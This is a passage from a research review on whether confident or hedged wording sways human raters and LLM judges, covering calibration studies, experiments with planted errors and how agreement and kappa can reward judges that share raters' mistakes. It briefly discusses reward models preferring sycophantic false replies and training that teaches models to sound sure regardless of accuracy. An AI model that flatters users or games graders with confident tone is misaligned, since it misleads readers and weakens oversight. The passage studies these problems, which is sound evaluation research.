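The most direct test of newer judges is Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions, and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the answers. The wrong answer became emphatic ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously"), and the right one was supposed to become hedged. The judge then had to pick the correct answer without a reference. In a separate test, the wrong answer came with an invented citation instead. These are the shares of pairs that each judge got right:

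| Judge | Emphatic wrong answer | Emphatic wrong answer, with a warning about confidence | Wrong answer with a fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (from 2025) | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made five mistakes in 500, which is the best published evidence that confident wording rarely leads a strong judge to accept a false answer. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in PolyJudge-Uncertain, it had no reference to rely on. But the questions have been public for years, so the models may have learned the answers in training. The paper's example of a hedged answer also contains no hedge, so some pairs may have been easier than intended.

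The tone's effect on the other two judges is harder to determine because Yin and colleagues don't report those judges' accuracy before the rewriting. Gemma 4 might have missed the same 7% of questions even if both answers had been worded plainly. Warning the judges about confident language roughly halved their errors, which suggests that tone caused some of them. But the hedged answer was always correct in this test, so a warning that simply made the judges favour hedged answers would also have raised their scores.

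The fake citations misled the judges far more than confident wording did. A judge that resists phrases like "It is an indisputable fact" may still accept a false claim that appears to have a source, so a good result on confident wording doesn't show that a judge resists persuasive falsehoods in general.

Lukassen and colleagues tested even newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but assertiveness was not among the nine biases they tested. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond chance, but no more than 6% for any general-purpose judge from 2026. Emotional tone and fake citations still affected the new judges as much as the old ones, so assertiveness bias may not have faded either. In the test of emotional tone, both answers were correct and one was clearer, so a change of tone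 could decide the verdict without the judge missing an error. Judges could likewise still prefer the more directly worded of two correct answers.

Published tests of assertiveness are at least one model generation behind. The newest models tested are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4, and they were tested only on short factual questions. For longer answers, the newest results come from models released in 2025. The evidence that judges almost always prefer the direct one of two correct answers comes from a single small model from 2024.

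## When confident wording is fair evidence of accuracy

Favouring confident answers can be reasonable when a person can't check a claim, because people who sound sure are often better informed than people who sound doubtful. Whether it is reasonable for a human rater or a model judge depends on how closely a chatbot's apparent confidence matches its accuracy, and on whether the rater or judge could have checked the answer instead.

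### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it in 1995 as a game-theoretic model. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes the model and reports the first experiments to test all of it. The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure their evidence makes them, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. If both assumptions hold and two people want the same outcome, the one who knows less will defer to the one who knows more. The pair can then reach the best joint decision even if neither can put the evidence into words.

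Confident wording is fair evidence of accuracy only when the speaker and listener share a goal. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the buyer, but the buyer has little reason to trust the dealer's confidence, because the dealer gains from a sale whether or not the car is good.

Pulford and colleagues tested the model by giving two people evidence of different quality and paying them according to their choices. In one task, each pair had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One person had a computer-made picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a picture that resembled nobody in particular. The pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of trials. In an easier task about the sizes of shapes, they agreed on the right answer about 85% of the time. They did about as well on this task by text message as face to face, so wording and timing can convey confidence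 without tone of voice. The heuristic failed predictably in one experiment, where people with dominant personalities were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, independently chose the same name. They asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the stocks rose, and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made. Similarly, a rater may overlook errors in an assertive text.

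According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a case in which two witnesses testified about a car accident. People at first believed the confident witness more, but they found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they see evidence of how well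 it matches a source's accuracy.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either confident or unsure, and either right or wrong. Participants who learned the true answer after each guess rated the confident but wrong adviser the least credible. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, and it made no difference whether the advice was right.

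In a third version, participants could pay a small price to find out whether the adviser was right. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% paid at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among people who never paid, the confident adviser was about twice as persuasive as the unsure one. Among those who did pay, confidence made no difference to persuasiveness, although people who choose to check may differ from the rest in other ways.

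Paid raters are in much the same position as these participants. Looking up a claim takes time, and they often don't learn whether an answer they accepted was true. Confident wording may therefore lead them to miss errors partly by discouraging them from looking up claims. Checking confident answers less is reasonable if they are much more accurate than less confident ones.

### How far a marker should move a grader

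In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models released by 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They used 49 different prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%, while random guessing would have scored 25%.

To turn this into advice for a grader, we also need to know how often the models were right overall. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of all answers and 17% of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers was roughly

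(0.20 × 0.47) / 0.17 ≈ 55%,

which leaves about 45% right. Bayes' rule says that a grader should multiply the odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio of the marker, which compares how often the marker appears in right answers and in wrong ones:

strengthener: 24% / 17% ≈ 1.4

weakener: 10% / 17% ≈ 0.58.

The effect depends on what the grader believed beforehand:

| Grader's estimate before seeing the marker | After a strengthener | After a weakener |
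|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 58% | 37% |
| 80% | 85% | 70% |

A strengthener justifies a rise of at most about 8 points, and a weakener justifies a fall of at most about 13. Some penalty for hedging is therefore fair, and it should be larger than any bonus for emphasis. On the scale that reward models use, the fair penalty is only about half a point relative to an unmarked answer, whereas the OpenAssistant reward model scored hedged openings nearly six points below plain ones.

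Even these ratios may overstate how much confident wording helps a grader compare two answers to the same question. The figures pool 57 subjects and nine models, so part of the gap may exist because models hedge more on hard questions. Hedging would then help a grader spot a hard question, but not choose between two answers to it. Part of the gap may also come from differences between models, since two of the smaller ones used more weakeners than strengtheners.

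The marker should lose its influence once the grader has checked the answer:

P(right | marker and check) = P(right | check).

### Learning what a chatbot's confidence means

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people can learn how reliably an AI's wording indicates its accuracy. In their first experiment, participants got no feedback and relied on strengthened and plain openings about equally. In the next three, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. They saw Marvin's full answer, chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing.

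With this scoring, relying on an answer gains points on average whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so a small difference in accuracy can justify a large difference in behaviour. If Marvin had been as accurate as the nine models, relying on strengthened answers would have gained 0.06 points per question (0.53 − 0.47), and relying on hedged ones would have lost 0.36. Answers with neither kind of marker were right only about 45% of the time on the figures above, so relying on them would have lost 0.10. That group includes some answers with lukewarm markers such as "fairly sure", so the figure for plain statements is uncertain. Still, the participants' trust in strengtheners seems easier to defend than their equal trust in plain statements.

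In one version of the game, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones. Players learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. In the other two versions, Marvin broke the pattern five times in the first 20 rounds and then followed it perfectly:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
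|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with weakeners | 66% | 98% |

A player who followed Marvin's confidence markers would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds and all of the last 30. Players whose Marvin had been overconfident kept making mistakes after its wording became reliable, while those whose Marvin had been underconfident recovered almost completely. The researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

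The game suggests that people can use markers well if the markers are accurate and feedback is immediate. A rater who grades single answers from many unnamed models has neither, and can't learn whether one model's "I'm certain" is more reliable than another's.

### Whether current models' wording tracks their accuracy

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well newer models' wording separates right answers from wrong ones. They collected human ratings of how confident various phrases sound and trained a small model to score new answers in the same way. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that the wording carries no information, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. These are the results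 for three sets of factual questions:

| Model and prompt | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to hedge when unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b, question only | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, told to hedge when unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B, question only | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B, told to hedge when unsure | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

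The default wording of these models was often little better than a coin toss as a guide to accuracy. GPT-5-mini's 0.76 on SimpleQA is an exception, but this test counts refusals as zero confidence, so part of that score may come from refusals. The figures for the nine older models imply a score of about 0.56 if we rank strengthened answers highest, then unmarked ones, then hedged ones. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it gives no sign that default wording had become much more informative by 2025. Asking for hedges raised every score in the table, and Tao and colleagues improved a smaller Qwen model further by fine-tuning it.

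The meaning of a marker also shifts between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. They then used the average confidence behind each marker to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same task and 0.26 when they came from a different one.

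Most models ranked their markers in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A grader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses. The method also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time would count as confident.

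The wording of smaller open models is a poor guide to their accuracy in several languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the confidence that native speakers read into hedges with how often the answers were right. When mid-sized models answered in their own words, the average gap between the two was about 49 percentage points. In the main multiple-choice tests, calibration was best in English and improved with model size. Speakers of different languages also read similar phrases differently. For example, Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into very doubtful phrases than English speakers did.

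Training could weaken the signal further. A strengthener is informative only because a model uses it more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If graders reward strengtheners, and training teaches the model to use them in every answer, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and they no longer provide evidence of accuracy. Like the car dealer, a model trained this way is rewarded for sounding sure whether or not it is right. Graders who reasonably guessed from tone would together have made tone uninformative.

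### When the preference becomes a bias

When a grader judges factual correctness with a reliable reference answer, confident wording should not change the verdict on anything the reference settles. In EMBER, GPT-4o had the reference answer but still rejected many correct answers when they were hedged. Even if hedged answers are less accurate in general, that would not justify these rejections, although some of the hedges were close to refusals. Tone also should not affect judgments of correctness when two answers make the same claim, because both are right or both are wrong.

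A grader who can't check an answer may use its tone as evidence, but only as much as the model's record on similar questions justifies. One way to test this is to ask the grader how likely each answer is to be right, then compare confident and hedged answers that received the same probability. If the grader gave tone its proper weight, confident and hedged answers rated 70% likely to be right should be right equally often. If 60% of the confident ones and 80% of the hedged ones are right, the grader gave confidence too much credit. The opposite result would mean the grader gave it too little.

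Guessing from confident wording that a claim is correct can be reasonable and still produce a bad label. Someone who reads "correct" on an error label will assume that the rater checked the claim. If the rater judged only the tone, the label adds nothing that the reader couldn't already see in the text.

Usefulness needs a separate test, because wording affects what readers do. Suppose that readers rely on plain and emphatic answers and look up hedged ones, as most of Zhou and colleagues' participants did. The trivia game's scoring then gives each answer a value to the reader:

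| Answer | Plain or emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 |

A grader who knows the truth should prefer direct wording for a right answer and hedged wording for a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini tends to choose the more direct of two correct answers, which is defensible as a judgment of usefulness but not of correctness, which it was asked to judge. Preferring the emphatic version of a wrong answer is not defensible as a judgment of either.

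The value of a hedge also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If relying on a right answer gains one point and relying on a wrong one loses four points instead of one, a reader benefits on average only from relying on answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. A model that is 70% sure should then hedge, and a grader who marks it down for hedging because the answer happened to be right would be teaching it to give readers worse advice.

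## Whether people and judges make the same mistakes on the same answers

People and model judges could favour confident wording by the same amount and still make different mistakes. Suppose a group of raters and a model judge each accept 20% of false answers when the wording is plain and 30% when it is emphatic. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both accept

0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the plain false answers

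0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the emphatic ones.

If they are fooled by exactly the same answers, the figures are 20% and 30%. Each grader's own error rates are the same either way, but raters who checked the judge's work would catch 70% of the emphatic falsehoods it had accepted if the errors were independent, and none if they were shared.

To tell these cases apart, a study has to give people and judges the same answers, instructions and scoring, and compare their verdicts on each answer. Most of the evidence on assertiveness comes from separate studies with different tasks. EMBER gave people and judges the same kind of replies but reports only averages.

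People and judges will also make the same mistakes on questions that are hard for both, however the answers are worded. The clearest sign of a shared assertiveness bias would be a false answer that both reject when it is worded plainly and both accept when it is worded emphatically. None of the studies closest to a direct comparison measured this.

### Planted factual errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

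Pairing the answers in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200. None of the judges had a reference answer. People chose the better answer or declared a tie, and the models followed a prompt that listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, with a tie counting as half a win:

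expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

Applying this formula to the published ratings of the longer answers shows how well a correct answer would do against a flawed one:

| Grader | Against one minor error | Against several minor errors | Against several major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 52% | 58% | 59% |
| Experts | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| Claude-1 | 58% | 69% | 88% |
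| GPT-4 | 60% | 83% | 97% |

All four kinds of grader barely penalized an answer for having one minor error. They differed much more on major errors, which the crowdworkers mostly overlooked or forgave and GPT-4 almost always marked down.

The models had a different weakness. Both rated answers with several major errors above correct answers with bad grammar, while the experts strongly preferred the correct ones. But when Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to rate accuracy alone, it reversed the order, rating the ungrammatical answers 1018 and those with major errors 794. It had evidently detected many of the errors but given them less weight than grammar in its overall ratings. The crowdworkers did little better when asked about accuracy alone, rating short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 against 963).

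The study also found that crowdworkers and GPT-4 ranked the twelve kinds of answer similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between their average ratings. They agreed much less on individual comparisons, where their kappa was only 0.11 (0 is chance agreement). GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.51.

The low kappa doesn't prove that people and models made different mistakes. Agreement could also be low because each comparison had only about one crowd verdict, sometimes from a careless or undecided worker, and because people declared more ties than the models did. The kappa also covers every comparison, including those between two flawed answers. A better measure would use only the comparisons between a correct answer and one with factual errors, and count how often the crowdworker and the model both chose the one with errors.

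Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers and models can respond very differently to the same factual errors. They did not vary assertiveness, so their results don't show whether a confident tone would mislead both on the same answers.

### Persuasive false answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared people's choices with those of the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The reward model had learned partly from human preferences. In each comparison, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the grader chose between a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake. The team instructed a language model to write agreeing replies that would deceive people subtly and convincingly.

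The reward model scored the false reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a detailed correction above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers compared each false reply with a detailed correction without looking anything up. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

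The 95% figure can't be compared with human judgments, because the crowdworkers never saw the brief corrections. These corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right." They were hedged, but they were also short and gave no explanation, so the result can't show how much the hedging mattered.

The detailed corrections allow a fairer comparison. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true, and people did worse on those it rated more likely. This suggests that people tend to find plausible the same falsehoods that models rate as plausible. But the comparison uses eight broad levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether people and the reward model chose the same false replies. The test may also have been harder for the reward model, because the team used a related reward model to pick the most appealing false reply from 4,096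 attempts.

Another part of the study measured assertiveness, which this experiment didn't vary separately from content. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more "authoritative and assertive" and which was more truthful. They used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted people's choices with the others held constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though assertiveness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis.

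That result links assertiveness to human choices in real preference data, but the control for truthfulness depended on the accuracy of GPT-4's fact-checking. If GPT-4 and the annotators both missed an error in an assertive answer, the regression would treat the choice as one between equally truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so such data may not show a general taste for flattery. The same could be true of assertiveness, since some of the confident answers that people choose are justified in being confident.

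### The same alterations shown to people and judges

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed people and models answers altered in controlled ways, such as by adding factual errors, fake references or richer formatting. Both kinds of judge were vulnerable to these changes, to varying degrees. A fake reference makes an answer seem more authoritative, but the study didn't vary how confidently the answers stated their claims.

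In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven model judges on answers to 4,500 questions. They added cues to the answers, such as a claim that most reviewers liked the answer, or reworded them with a few more scholarly terms. They found that these changes affected the judges' scores by amounts that depended on the change. Human raters checked answers that had been made slightly longer or more scholarly, and the researchers concluded that neither kind of rewording changed the quality people saw.

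That suggests a difference between people and judges, but the researchers used the human ratings to confirm that the rewording was harmless. If people had also scored the reworded answers higher, the researchers could have interpreted the change as a real improvement. Testing for a shared bias therefore requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on ratings from either people or judges.

Soumik (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the 2024 work on exam-style marking, compared plain prose answers with versions that had the same content but used headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people, one of them the author, judged 30 pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

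With only 60 human verdicts, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but not the gap between 57% and 97%. The two people agreed on just 53% of the pairs, so there was hardly any common human preference for the judges to share. Neither format was wrong, so the result shows a difference in taste and is not evidence about missed errors.

### Where human and model preferences diverge

Comparing how often people and judges choose one kind of answer can exaggerate how much their preferences differ. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models trained for extended reasoning with stories by other models. Seven students chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. A model judge chose it in 98.3% of the 60 pairs, although its scores for the two stories differed by only 0.41 points on average on a five-point scale. A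 judge with a slight but consistent preference can choose the same side almost every time, while people with a similar average preference but more varied tastes split their votes.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, avoid this problem by modelling the strength of each preference. They compared six judges with human labels on 2,780 scored answers and about 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. People favoured longer answers more than the judges did on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more credit for creativity, while the judges gave more credit for bold text. The differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, though the smaller sample made them harder to detect.

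The researchers examined 47 features of the text, none of which measured hedging or confidence. Adding one would reveal only part of what we want to know. Suppose that confidence affects both graders:

human score = quality + *c* × confidence

judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ* × confidence.

The method estimates *γ*, the extra effect of confidence on the judge. If people and the judge have the same bias, *c* is positive and *γ* is zero, so the method would find no difference between them. Detecting the shared bias would require a separate measure of quality.

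*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how researchers and four open models chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. Both favored answers with a wider variety of sources. In 12,249 comparisons, a typical increase in variety raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points among people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the models. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people marked down answers by about 10 points for a typical increase in citations that didn't match the reference list, while the models showed no comparable effect.

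These were correlations, and people could open the cited sources while the models could not, so some of the difference may come from access rather than judgment. When the researchers corrupted the reference lists, all four models became less likely to choose the altered answer. But they penalized ordinary but incorrect past years more than impossible future ones, so it's unclear how much they were responding to the validity of the citations.

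### The results side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the main earlier studies of assertiveness. It leaves out effect sizes because the studies measured different things.

| Grader | Study | Task | Reference supplied? | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Hosking and colleagues | Report errors in long texts | No | Fewer errors reported in assertive texts |
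| Online workers | Park and colleagues | Report errors in explanations | No | Fewer errors reported with confident wording |
| Nine crowd workers | Lee and colleagues (EMBER) | Mark short replies | Yes | No clear effect |
| Preference annotators | Zhou and colleagues (2024) | Choose the better text | No | Plain chosen most, hedged least |
| Five reward models | Fein and colleagues | Score short answers | No | Direct scored above hedged |
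| Five model judges | Lee and colleagues (EMBER) | Mark short replies | Yes | Hedged correct replies rejected more often |
| GPT-4o-mini | Datta and Baitalik | Choose the more correct answer | Yes | Direct chosen over hedged when both correct |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yin and colleagues | Choose the correct answer | No | Emphatic false answers rarely chosen |
| Crowdworkers, experts and two models | Wu and Aji | Compare answers with planted errors | No | Crowdworkers penalized major errors least; assertiveness not varied |
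| Crowdworkers and a reward model | Sharma and colleagues | Choose between a correction and a persuasive falsehood | No | Both chose more falsehoods on harder topics; assertiveness not varied separately |
| People and several models | Chen and colleagues | Compare altered answers | No | Both swayed, to varying degrees; assertiveness not varied |
| Two people and five models | *Judging the Judges* (2026) | Choose between two formats | No | Four models favoured formatting much more than people did; assertiveness not varied |
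| People and six models | Maia Polo and colleagues | Score or compare chatbot answers | No | People gave more credit for length; assertiveness not varied |
| Researchers and four models | Hou and colleagues | Compare answers with citations | Cited sources, for people only | Both favoured varied sources; only people clearly penalized mismatches; assertiveness not varied |

Most studies that varied assertiveness tested only people or only models, and most that compared the two varied something else. EMBER is the main exception, but its graders had the reference answer, and people are least likely to rely on tone when they have one.

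### What the shared order proves

The annotators in Zhou and colleagues' preference data, the OpenAssistant reward model and EMBER's judges (on GPT-4's correct replies) all ranked plain wording first, strengthened wording second and hedged wording last.

This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any grader would put hedged answers last because a hedge signals doubt, so only the order of plain and strengthened answers needs explaining. If each later result were a coin toss, both would match the first result a quarter of the time. The results also aren't independent, since the OpenAssistant model learned from those same preference data. Plain statements could come first because phrases like "I'm 100% certain" sound odd in an ordinary answer, and people and models could both have learned this from everyday writing.

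People and language-model judges resemble each other most clearly in their preferences and in their verdicts on correct replies, where a confident tone can't cause a grader to miss an error. The evidence on false replies is mixed. Confident wording led Park and colleagues' participants to report fewer errors, but it made most of EMBER's judges stricter with GPT-4's false replies. The reference answer may explain this difference.

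### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with several hundred questions, each with one true and one false answer written as ordinary chatbot replies. Experts would check every claim against sources before anyone changed the wording, so that tone couldn't influence their judgment of what is true. Researchers would then write hedged, plain and emphatic versions of each answer, changing only the words that express certainty or doubt and leaving out phrases that amount to a refusal.

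Paid raters, experts and model judges would all judge whether each answer contains a factual error, without a reference answer or a search engine. Each person would see only one version of any answer, and a mixture of wordings across answers, so that they couldn't get used to hedges as EMBER's raters might have. A separate round would collect preference labels.

For each false answer, the researchers would calculate the effect of tone on people and on each judge:

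effect of tone = share of verdicts accepting the emphatic version − share accepting the plain version.

Averaging these effects would show how biased each grader is, and correlating them across answers would show whether confident wording misleads people and judges on the same answers. The researchers would have to compare answers that were about equally believable when worded plainly, because confident wording may sway any grader more easily on borderline claims.

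The answer-by-answer comparison needs many more verdicts than the average does. With five people per version, the number that Sharma and colleagues used for each pair, the standard error of the effect for one answer could be as high as

√(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) ≈ 32 percentage points,

which would hide almost any real effect. Fifty people per version would reduce it to 10 points. For 200 false answers in three versions, that means 30,000 verdicts, and as many again for the true answers. This is a large study, but NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 preference labels for HelpSteer3. The judges would also need repeated runs, because random changes in their verdicts would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

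If the effects were positive for both people and judges and closely correlated, the two would share the bias in the way that matters most when one is used to check the other. If the effects were positive but uncorrelated, people would still catch many of the mistakes that confident wording causes in judges. If the effects on judges were near zero for false answers, but judges still preferred emphatic wording when both answers were correct, the judges would have a stylistic preference that people's missed errors don't explain.

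## What agreement with human labels proves about a judge

Model judges are usually tested by how often they agree with human labels. Separate mistakes by people and the judge lower that agreement, but when both make the same mistake on the same answer, their verdicts match and the mistake raises the judge's score.

### How shared errors raise agreement

Suppose people and a judge each give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer contains a factual error. People give the wrong verdict at rate *h* and the judge at rate *j*. Since there are only two possible verdicts, people and the judge agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*) and both wrong with probability *hj*. The covariance of their errors, *c*, measures how much more often their mistakes coincide than that:

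c = P(both wrong) − hj.

Each grader's own error rate is fixed, so if the chance that both are wrong rises by *c*, the chance that both are right must also rise by *c*. Therefore

agreement = (1 − h)(1 − j) + hj + 2c.

The judge's accuracy is 1 − *j*, which doesn't depend on *c*. Suppose people and the judge are each wrong about 20% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. If they are wrong about exactly the same answers, *c* is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 and they agree 100% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases.

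A perfect judge would agree with these people only 80% of the time, because it would disagree whenever they were wrong. Rearranging the formula shows when an imperfect judge does better than that:

agreement = 1 − h − j + 2 × P(both wrong).

This is higher than the perfect judge's 1 − *h* whenever people share more than half of the imperfect judge's mistakes.

An agreement rate is compatible with a wide range of accuracy. If people are wrong about a share *h* of answers and the judge disagrees with them on a share *d*, the judge's error rate can be anywhere from |*h* − *d*| to *h* + *d*. For example, if people are right about 80% of answers and a judge agrees with them on 80%, roughly GPT-4's agreement rate in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The same calculation applies to pairwise grading if one answer really is better and the graders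 can't declare a tie.

### A worked example

Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers they collected, while paid raters reported errors in 2.2%. If both rates describe the same answers and every error the raters reported was real, then 246 out of 1,000 assertive answers would contain an error, of which the raters would report 22 and miss 224. Both rates are uncertain, so this example only illustrates how large the effect could be.

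A judge that never reports an error agrees with the raters on 978 answers, or 97.8%. A perfect judge reports all 246 errors, including the 224 that the raters missed, so it agrees with them on only 776 answers, or 77.6%.

The formula gives the same result for the silent judge. The raters' error rate is 0.224 and the judge's is 0.246. The judge makes every mistake that the raters make, so *c* is 0.224 − 0.224 × 0.246 ≈ 0.169, and

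agreement ≈ 0.585 + 0.055 + 2 × 0.169 ≈ 97.8%.

More than a third of the silent judge's agreement comes from the 2*c* term.

The assumption that the raters raised no false alarms favours the perfect judge. If all 22 of their reports were false alarms, the perfect judge would agree with them on 73.2% of answers.

A developer might look for assertiveness bias by calculating agreement separately for each tone. The authors found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers, and the raters reported them in 7.1%. On the same assumptions, the perfect judge would agree with the raters on 94.6% of cautious answers and 77.6% of assertive ones, while the silent judge would agree on 92.9% and 97.8%. This comparison would make the perfect judge look worse on assertive answers and the silent judge look especially good on them.

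### Correcting for chance

The silent judge's 97.8% looks good partly because the raters rarely report errors, so any judge that also rarely reports them will agree with the raters most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but gave their verdicts independently:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

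A kappa of 0 is chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement. For the perfect judge, which reports errors in 24.6% of answers, chance agreement with the raters is

0.246 × 0.022 + 0.754 × 0.978 ≈ 0.743,

so its kappa is (0.776 − 0.743) / (1 − 0.743) ≈ 0.13. For the silent judge, chance agreement is 97.8%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

The table adds two more judges, neither of which raises false alarms. One copies the raters' verdicts, and the other finds the 22 errors they reported and half of those they missed:

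| Judge | Errors reported per 1,000 answers | Accuracy | Agreement with raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports an error | 0 | 75.4% | 97.8% | 0 |
| Copies the raters | 22 | 77.6% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Also finds half of the errors they missed | 134 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 246 | 100% | 77.6% | 0.13 |

Kappa correctly ranks the perfect judge above the silent one, but among the other three judges it falls as accuracy rises. If a judge starts from the raters' verdicts, its kappa drops each time it correctly reports an error they missed. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. Agreement that comes from missing the same errors still counts in a judge's favor, because kappa is calculated only from the two sets of verdicts and not from the truth.

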